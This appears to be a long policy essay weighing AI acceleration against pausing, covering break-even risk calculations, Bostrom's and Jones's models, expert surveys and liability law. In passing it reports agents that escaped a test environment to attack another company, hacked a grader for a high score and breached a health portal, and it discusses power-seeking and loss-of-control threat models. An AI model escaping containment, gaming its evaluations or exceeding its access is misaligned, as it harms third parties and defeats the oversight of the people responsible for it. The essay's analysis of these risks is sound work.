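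In a Fortune commentary (2023), the writer asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. In another Fortune commentary (2023), the writer complained that Andreessen's kind of optimism leaves no room for doubt.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that makes a broader version of the same argument. Its co-founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name BasedBeffJezos. Supporters believe unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI, can solve poverty, war and climate change. They call their opponents doomers or "decels", short for decelerationists. Some also want to spread consciousness through the universe, so saving people alive now is only part of their goal.

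Heads of AI companies usually make the promise without accusing anyone of murder. Altman predicted enormous gains from faster science in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, but he also wrote that alignment had to be solved. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in spring 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade.

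Others use the promise of AI to dismiss the danger. The technology entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, expects the most magical period any generation has lived through, and thinks most people who call AI dangerous do so because it makes them important. His evidence is mainly about jobs, such as the fact that American unemployment stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026. That is a fair reply to anyone who predicted mass unemployment by now, but it has no bearing on whether AI will cure diseases or escape human control.

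Amodei shows that someone can fully accept AI's promise and still want precaution. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggests that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, and says he talks so much about risk because he sees it as the main obstacle to that future. Two years later he called for pacing. These positions are consistent because someone who expects enormous benefits also has more to lose from a disaster that prevents them. Losing those benefits permanently through extinction would be worse than receiving them a year late.

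### What a year of delay costs

Whether a delay would save more lives than it loses depends on how much it lowers the chance of extinction. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives. To save as many people alive today, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 60 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent fewer deaths, a smaller reduction would be enough.

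| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost by a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 million | 0.73 points |
| Half | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| A tenth | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| A hundredth | 600,000 | 0.007 points |

Even if AI would prevent every death, someone who puts the risk at 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate, should accept a year's delay that lowers it to 9.3%. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the delay would have to remove almost three quarters of it. If the risk is 0.5%, a year's delay would lead to more deaths than it could prevent. Two people can therefore agree about the benefits of AI and the value of a life but disagree about a pause because they estimate the risk differently.

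The table counts all lives equally, though most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them 10 more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the figure in the first row would fall from 0.73 points to about 0.18. If AI could restore the old to youth, as Bostrom hopes, this correction would not apply, because the old would have as many future years to lose as anyone else.

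If launching an AI a year early adds a percentage point of extinction risk, it causes 82 million deaths on average, more than the 60 million it could prevent. If failing to prevent deaths is murder, as Andreessen charges, then so is causing them by launching too early. Hardly anyone would call either one murder, but Andreessen can't apply the word only to those who want to wait.

Nobody can measure a change of 0.7 points in the risk of extinction, so the calculation doesn't settle when to launch. But it does show that advocates of delay need a reason to think the extra time would make AI safer, and that their opponents need a reason to think the risk is small or the time would be wasted.

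### Now, later or never

Bostrom's 2026 paper contains the most detailed case for speed. He considers only the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that AI kills everyone is x, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

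The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of about 33%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence only with never building it. A patient who would rather have a dangerous operation than none may still prefer to wait a month for a better surgeon, and almost nobody who wants a pause proposes never building powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose call for a global ban Bostrom criticises, appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

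Average life expectancy is also a strange thing to maximise by itself. Bostrom notes that x can stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the share of humanity that dies. An AI that killed 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would call that a success. We therefore can't use the simple model to decide what risk is acceptable. Partly for this reason, Bostrom adds risk aversion and fairness later in the paper.

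His next model allows waiting. People go on dying at a yearly rate m₀ until the launch, and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The risk begins at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r as safety research advances. Waiting a little longer is worth it as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths in the meantime, which gives a best waiting time of

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The table applies this formula with Bostrom's death rates, 1/40 before launch and 1/1,400 afterwards. A risk that "falls 10% a year" goes from 20% to 18% in the first year.

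| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor nearly useless. If the research is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is nearly useless, waiting mostly means more people die before powerful AI arrives, so even a 50% risk is worth taking at once.

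These waits are too short, though, because Bostrom simplifies the death rate. He assumes that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5%, die each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to about 0.75%. His rate gives the right average lifespan, but it treats a child and a 90-year-old as equally likely to die this year, so it overstates the deaths during a short delay more than threefold. At the real rate, a 10% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting about five years, instead of not waiting at all. This estimate is still rough, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The correction matters most for delays of a few years, which are the ones people are arguing about.

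Bostrom tests several other assumptions. Many people care less about benefits far in the future, which usually favours waiting because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life would be much better after the launch, that favours launching sooner. People's reluctance to gamble with the life they already have favours waiting, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. None of these assumptions changes his general result that waits should usually be short.

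He also separates the time before superintelligence is technically possible from the time between building it and putting it to full use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. Weeks or months of very rapid progress might follow, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then much slower progress. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years.

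Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria relies on the same idea, but he thinks current models are already close enough to the dangerous ones for a pause to be worthwhile. If he is right, Bostrom's reasoning supports slowing down now.

Bostrom's advice also depends on developers being able to pause when they get there. He observes that a developer with a lead can use it to work on safety, but that the leads are only a few months long and nobody is sure who is ahead. Companies that have raced to build superintelligence would be trying to pause just when they have the most to lose by stopping. If they can't pause, moving quickly at first only brings the danger sooner.

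He also worries about pauses. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and leave people unwilling to try again. It may push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) nevertheless reads both this paper and one by Amodei as cases for accelerationism, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. That label is too strong for this paper, whose proposal includes a deliberate pause at the most dangerous point. But Häggström is right to worry about how people will use the paper, because the 97% figure is much easier to repeat than the conditions attached to it.

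The risks and benefits also fall on different people. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a five-year delay and has fewer years to lose if AI goes wrong, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain. This is a serious moral argument, and comfortable people who call for delay should answer it. It would be stronger if those groups had a say in the decision, since the people now deciding how fast to develop AI are mostly neither poor nor ill.

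### How much danger economic growth is worth

Besides longer lives, Andreessen expects AI to make everyone much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examines how much danger such wealth would justify. He told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that AI could be more important than electricity or the internet and also more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

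In his first model, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To compare the two, he values a year of life at about $250,000, a figure implied by how Americans act and roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so AI is worth using. At a 2% chance, the equivalent loss rises to 12%, and the best choice is to shut the AI down at once.

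As people get richer they value their lives more, and at some point more growth is no longer worth the risk of extinction. When that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. People would then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. At γ = 2, the benefit of extra income shrinks much faster and well-being has a ceiling. People would stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer at a 4% risk of extinction.

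In Jones's second model, people face the risk of extinction only once, when they adopt the AI, and AI can also lengthen lives. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. "Infinite wealth" stands for the most extreme economic forecasts, in which growth accelerates without limit.

| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
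|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, going from rapid growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24. Jones explains that a longer life and a lower extinction risk are "in the same units" because both mean a smaller chance of dying, whereas people who already have plenty of money gain little from more.

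If extra income loses value as fast as many economists assume, wealth is a weak reason to hurry, at least in rich countries, and the necessity argument depends mostly on medicine. Jones points out that people in poor countries, where extra income still changes lives, might reasonably accept more danger for growth. But extinction would kill them too, and neither they nor their governments control the leading AI companies.

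These percentages have the same limitation as Bostrom's 97%, because they compare only using AI with not using it. Jones adds that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk any further before applying his calculation. Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include a pause. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code that calculates the best length of pause, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

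Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a random 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and anyone who agrees should accept less risk than he allows in his table.

### Whether the cures need superintelligence

People who argue that humanity needs powerful AI soon assume that slowing frontier AI would slow medical progress. Slowing frontier AI would be less of a problem if narrower tools could deliver most of the benefits.

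AI's achievements in medicine so far give this hope some support. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does in minutes what could take a laboratory months or years. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that radiologists who used AI found at least as many cancers with 44% less reading work. Each system does only one kind of job, and neither is anything like a superintelligence.

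It's harder to say how many lives such tools have saved. Knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a drug, which still has to be designed, tested and manufactured. Finding more cancers, or finding them with less work, doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people die of cancer. This evidence supports the claim that AI can speed up parts of medicine, but it is far from showing that powerful AI would prevent most deaths soon after it arrived, which the first row of the break-even table assumes.

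Defenders of acceleration reasonably reply that medicine depends on the whole economy, not just on clever research. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put an MRI scanner in every hospital, because the scanners needed industries that didn't yet exist, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. On this view, better medical AI alone won't cure ageing or Alzheimer's disease. People would need general-purpose agents that can do most kinds of work, and the abilities that make such agents useful also make them dangerous.

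The argument is stronger for ageing than for many other causes of death. People already know how to prevent a large share of deaths from infection, and the main obstacles are a lack of money, clinics or political will rather than a lack of intelligence. General-purpose agents might help prevent these deaths too, by making people richer, but it would be hard to call superintelligence the only way to do so.

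How long it makes sense to wait for superintelligence also depends on what narrower tools can achieve. Bostrom considers what would happen if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Most people alive could then expect to live another 50 years, so they could use those decades to make AI safer. Fewer people would die during that wait than during a 10-year delay at present death rates. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away. Even so, spending money on specialised medical AI would save lives and make it less harmful to delay superintelligence.

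### Whether precaution would delay them

A rule delays cures only if it slows something that cures depend on. An outside audit of a frontier developer may take staff time and postpone a release by some weeks. The loss of life from that delay is a small fraction of the loss from a year's pause, so a much smaller gain in safety would justify the audit. A limit on training the largest models would do more to slow general-purpose agents, but it need not affect AlphaFold or a breast-screening program. Andreessen does not distinguish between these cases when he writes of "any deceleration of AI".

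A lack of powerful AI may not be what holds medicine back, either. Bostrom doubts that systems a little short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Delay would still matter if every drug took eight years to test, because a drug invented a year later would reach patients a year later. But if laboratories are already producing more promising drugs than hospitals can test, inventing them faster will help little until testing speeds up. Someone who wants to save lives soon might then do more good by reforming drug trials than by fighting AI regulation.

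Badly designed rules could do real damage, as Bostrom also warns. They might delay useful medical products with paperwork while leaving the most dangerous work unregulated. Regulators can reduce this problem by writing rules for how frontier models are developed and leaving the models' medical uses to the authorities that already oversee medicine. The boundary won't always be clear, because a laboratory may want to use a frontier model to design drugs.

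Some accelerationists also doubt that waiting would make AI safer. They point out that engineers made planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia safer by using them, noticing what went wrong and fixing it, and that people learned little by stopping to think about dangers in the abstract. They argue that a pause would interrupt the same process of trial and error in AI.

History supports them on those technologies, and when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they revealed faults that might not have appeared on paper. But people can learn from failures only if they survive them and stay in control afterwards. Investigators can examine the wreckage of even the worst plane crash and redesign the plane, but if an AI system takes over, nobody can fix the next version. The value of learning from use is also a reason to go slowly enough for people to learn. Pacing leaves the existing models in use while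 researchers study them, so it keeps much of what accelerationists value in deployment.

### Whether people not yet born count

All the calculations for living people leave out everyone who might be born later, and including them can change the answer enormously. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could support about 10²³ people at a time. On that estimate, each second that humanity delays settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

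Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though this sounds like an extreme argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last years or decades. Even a delay of a million years would waste only a small part of what is available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

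On this view, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Counting only people alive now, the required reduction is as high as 0.7 percentage points. The difference is so large that the weight someone gives to future people can affect their judgment of a delay more than anything they believe about medicine or AI.

Bostrom's two papers are consistent with each other. In 2003 he already noted that someone who cares mainly about existing people should emphasize speed more, because those people benefit from new technology only if it arrives before they die. The 2026 paper develops that view and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

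People who favour acceleration reject the cosmic argument for several reasons. One is that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing law will do in 20 years, and no one would accept a terrible war now because of a calculation about the distant future. They conclude that we should judge policies by the effects we can foresee, which, for a delay in AI, include the deaths of people whom faster medical progress would have saved.

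That objection is a good reason not to rely on figures like 10²³, but a weaker reason to ignore future people altogether. If everyone dies, there will be no grandchildren, and we don't need to forecast the next billion years to know that. A person can also care about the next few generations without believing that anyone will ever leave the solar system.

Accelerationists also argue that extinction caused by AI would differ from extinction caused by an asteroid. An asteroid might leave a dead planet, but AI systems would probably survive and might build a civilisation of their own. In that case the disaster would be the killing of eight billion people, but the universe would not be empty. Many people reply that such a civilisation would be worthless if the machines had no conscious experience. Accelerationists answer that conscious minds needn't be biological.

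They may be right about consciousness, since nobody understands it well enough to settle the matter. But conscious machines could have lives of little value, or want things that people would find pointless or cruel. Anyone who hopes humanity's successors will be worth having therefore has a reason to support alignment research.

In Jones's model, counting future people can favour either caution or risk-taking, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. This result again comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people can have the same long lives after waiting a few years for safer AI, future generations lose very little from the wait and have a much better chance of being born.

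A person can reject the cosmic argument and still support some delay. Some accelerationists say they would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a 10-year delay that cut it by one. The break-even calculation gives the same answers, since it requires a cut of 0.7 points for a one-year delay and about 7 points for a 10-year delay. These accelerationists oppose a pause because they think the risk of extinction is very low and a pause would do little to reduce it.

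## The argument that the danger is small or will take care of itself

Some of the most powerful people in the industry put the risk of extinction close to zero, so they have little reason to accept a delay. Jensen Huang says extinction won't happen. Other executives accept that AI could do serious harm but expect customers, courts and engineers to prevent it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, expects this too and says superintelligence will be safe if everyone has it.

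### "A 0% chance"

In a CBS interview in September 2026, Huang said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang also called AI safety concerns legitimate and wanted companies to put engineers to work on safety instead of scaring people.

Huang can hold both views if the legitimate concerns are about ordinary failures. He also denied only that AI would kill everyone by 2030, so someone could agree with him and still think that it might do so in 2040.

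Taken literally, though, 0% is a much stronger claim than "very unlikely", because no evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Someone who starts at 0.1% should move to about 2% after seeing something 20 times more likely if AI is dangerous than if it isn't.

In December 2025, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI takeover was "extremely unlikely" (Ticong, 2025, *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan*). By July 2026 he was calling the end of humanity "complete nonsense" (Axios, 2026, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*). He was probably speaking loosely, but his language became firmer during a year in which models from OpenAI and Meta broke into other companies' systems. Those break-ins should have made him at least slightly less dismissive.

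He argued to Rogan that AI gets safer as it gets stronger, because developers use much of the extra computing power to make it more accurate. This is a good argument about chatbots that invent facts, but a weaker one about agents that pursue the wrong goal, because a more capable agent can do more damage with the same fault.

Huang also told Axios that policymakers shouldn't restrict AI over scenarios that haven't happened. That rule is sensible for frequent, small harms but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to pass a law.

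### Technical reasons for doubt

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, has much more detailed reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the extremes of the field as LeCun, with a P(doom) of effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with 99%.

Some of LeCun's doubts are about language models, which write their answers one small piece at a time. Suppose each piece has a chance e of making the answer wrong, and the model can't recover from a mistake. An answer of n pieces then has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being correct. If e is 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 pieces and 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun concludes that such models can't plan reliably, and that human-level intelligence will need a different design that better models how the physical world works.

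Many researchers had similar doubts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. But LeCun's formula gives such bleak results only if mistakes are permanent. A model that notices and corrects its errors can finish long tasks, as agents now do. OpenAI's agents had to complete a long series of steps to escape from their test environment and attack Hugging Face, and the attack was just as serious for Hugging Face whether or not the agents counted as generally intelligent.

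LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. People want status and control because they evolved as social animals, he says, and machines didn't. This is a good reply to the fear that an AI will want power for its own sake, but the more serious worry is that it will seek power as a means to something else. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and when nobody can switch the system off. Similarly, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the grader to get a high score, though nobody had designed them to want to cheat.

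LeCun proposes building AI that can act only in ways that satisfy the goals and safety limits in its design. He compares this to the jet engine, which engineers made extremely reliable through decades of refinement. The plan may be good, but companies are mainly building other kinds of AI. If LeCun is right that language models lack dependable limits but wrong about how capable they can become, his criticism of them is a reason to worry.

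Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their argument more on the pace of adoption than on AI's limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and governments to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them.

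Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's abilities from its power, which depends on the access people give it. Companies can restrict that access with permissions, monitoring and automatic shutdowns, much as they do with other software and with employees. In a well-known story, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system so bad at interpreting instructions would fail at much smaller jobs first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They support rules on transparency and incident reporting, but oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted developers, because that would concentrate power and make a single failure more damaging.

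Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect people to learn to control AI in safer settings before it acquires dangerous powers, so their argument can be checked against events. This is most likely to go wrong inside AI companies. A hospital may take 10 years to adopt an agent, but a frontier developer can give a new agent access to its own computers on the day it finishes training. No customer had adopted the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But people noticed the attack, the damage was minimal and OpenAI slowed its training to work on safety, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a normal technology to develop.

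### What AI researchers believe

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They described the subject only vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those contacted. They randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction.

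| Question | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| How likely is this to happen because humans can't control advanced AI? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| How likely are AI advances to cause this within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Overall, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of disaster doesn't necessarily want to slow down. Although 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, 38% would have been most optimistic with faster progress and 35% with slower progress.

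The figures are much less reliable than they look. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the estimate for extinction through loss of control should be no higher than the estimate for extinction from AI advances in general. The median was twice as high. The same researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Wording can matter even more among the general public. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier study by the institute in which different wording changed people's estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000.

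Critics also object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them assumed the point of view of people who fear an existential catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that people who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is strong evidence that the result didn't come from people who were already worried about AI risk. It doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because someone who has hardly thought about the question may still say 5% when asked for a number.

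A self-selected audience can answer very differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when people at a public event at Harvard answered a similar question, their median was in the 40% to 60% range.

In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 10% who named misuse. Another 4% named alignment and control, which were counted separately. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, but they did not ask for probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening. The answers show that extinction is seldom researchers' main worry, but not that researchers consider the risk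 negligible.

Their sample isn't better than Grace's either. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final data are about 4% of the 99,516 they invited.

Both groups collected their answers long before the agents of 2026 appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer answers from a panel of experts, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for a world of slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

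| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These medians are closer to Huang's view of 2030 than to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. But the panel answered before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and even its lowest figure is above zero. The experts also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 70%. The general public thought it less likely than either group did, giving 35%.

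### Why a small chance can still matter

Even the panel's lowest estimate, 0.08%, implies an average of about 660,000 deaths, which is 0.08% of 820 million people, a tenth of the world's population. That is roughly half the number of people who die on the world's roads in a year, and hardly anyone thinks road safety takes care of itself. At 1%, the average rises to 8.2 million deaths.

Precautions can cause deaths too. Suppose powerful AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, as in one of the cases in the break-even table for a year's delay. Holding it back for a week of testing would then lead to about 115,000 more deaths. If the risk is 0.08%, the testing has to remove about 18% of it to save as many lives. A year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths, so it couldn't be worthwhile at that level of risk even if it made AI perfectly safe.

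A person who trusts the lowest estimate can therefore argue well against a long pause, but only weakly against inspections. Other industries take precautions against dangers of this size. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. A 0.08% chance by the end of 2030 is roughly 1 in 5,000 a year, and the outcome would be far worse than a reactor accident.

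Justifying precautions by a small chance of disaster can go too far. People can imagine such a chance in almost anything, and if the imagined disaster is bad enough, no precaution seems excessive. The remedy is to ask for a mechanism that could cause the disaster and for evidence that the mechanism is real. The fear of losing control of AI passes this test better than most remote fears, because researchers have described the mechanism and companies have already seen small examples of it.

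### Customers, liability and existing law

On 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Zuckerberg (2026) replied on X that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. He argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that labs "face significant liability" if their models cause harm. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait, and that other labs could engage independent evaluators as Meta does. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Huang took a similar position the same day, saying that companies should pause if they notice that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

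Zuckerberg is right about the failures that customers notice. Nobody wants an assistant that books the wrong flight or deletes their files, and a company that fixes such faults will sell more. That incentive probably explains much of the progress in making AI follow instructions.

Customers have much less reason to pay for other people's safety than for their own. A criminal wants an agent that does exactly what it is told, so the market rewards obedience even though other people suffer. Customers also can't discipline a company over a model it hasn't sold yet. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, before any customer could refuse to use them.

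Competition also creates an incentive to hurry. A month earlier, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that even a two-month lead in AI was "incredibly valuable". If he is right, a lab that spends two extra months on safety gives up a large advantage, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know about it. Meta's delay of Muse shows that a company will sometimes do this, but not that companies will do it often enough, or when the product is more important to them.

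Liability is meant to give companies a financial reason to prevent harm to others by making them pay for it. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why this fails when the harm is greater than the company can pay. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the company's assets. Society is best off when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A company that can lose no more than its assets will instead make x + p(x)y as small as possible, and if y is much smaller than h, it will spend too little on care.

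Suppose that a company worth $500 billion could adopt a safeguard that halves the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. This would save society $50 billion a year on average, but the company would save only 0.5% of its own value, or $2.5 billion. It would therefore adopt the safeguard if it cost $2 billion but not if it cost $3 billion, although society would gain at any cost below $50 billion. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue the company, but the people who run it would die too. That gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but only if they believe in the danger.

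A company as rich as Meta or Google could pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears from a botnet, but a start-up that caused the same damage with a model it had downloaded for free could not.

Liability does have an advantage over regulation when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, as Shavell argued in an earlier paper, and AI companies certainly do. Regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm, or when victims can't work out whom to sue. All three conditions apply to AI, so there is a good case for using both. Governments can also make liability more effective by requiring companies to carry insurance. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk they took while they still can.

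Huang thinks that AI safety is mainly an engineering problem. Hong reports that Huang wants authorities to hold companies to existing laws before legislators write new ones, and that Trump also considers existing criminal and civil law sufficient. Huang warns that AI companies are really asking for relief from existing laws. A joint slowdown might indeed require an exemption from antitrust law, but Amodei also wants outside evaluators and common safety standards, which would give companies more obligations.

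Only engineers can make an AI system or an aeroplane safe. But aviation authorities still decide which planes may carry passengers, because an airline that needs a plane by spring isn't the best judge of whether it is ready.

### What happened in 2026

Companies had all of these incentives in 2026, and their agents misbehaved anyway. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. In one case in June, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

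*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared. By then, AI models had hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought it could control something far more capable.

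These cases don't show that companies are indifferent to safety. OpenAI published its own failures and slowed its training, which it probably wouldn't have done if it cared only about speed. The harm was also small enough for the companies to pay for, so Shavell's problem, in which the harm exceeds what a company can pay, hasn't arisen yet.

But several of the conditions that make liability work were missing. Victims of a breach can't sue if they don't know about it, and the Australian government didn't know for about three months. If companies expect to pay for only half the harm they cause, because the other half stays hidden, their incentive to prevent it falls by half. Nearly harmless incidents also lead to small claims, even when they reveal a fault that could be disastrous in a stronger system.

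Criminal law is weak here because American hacking law mostly punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI asked its agents to attack Hugging Face. A victim can still sue for negligence, but a court has to decide how much care is reasonable in a field with few standards. New testing rules could help by giving courts something to measure companies against.

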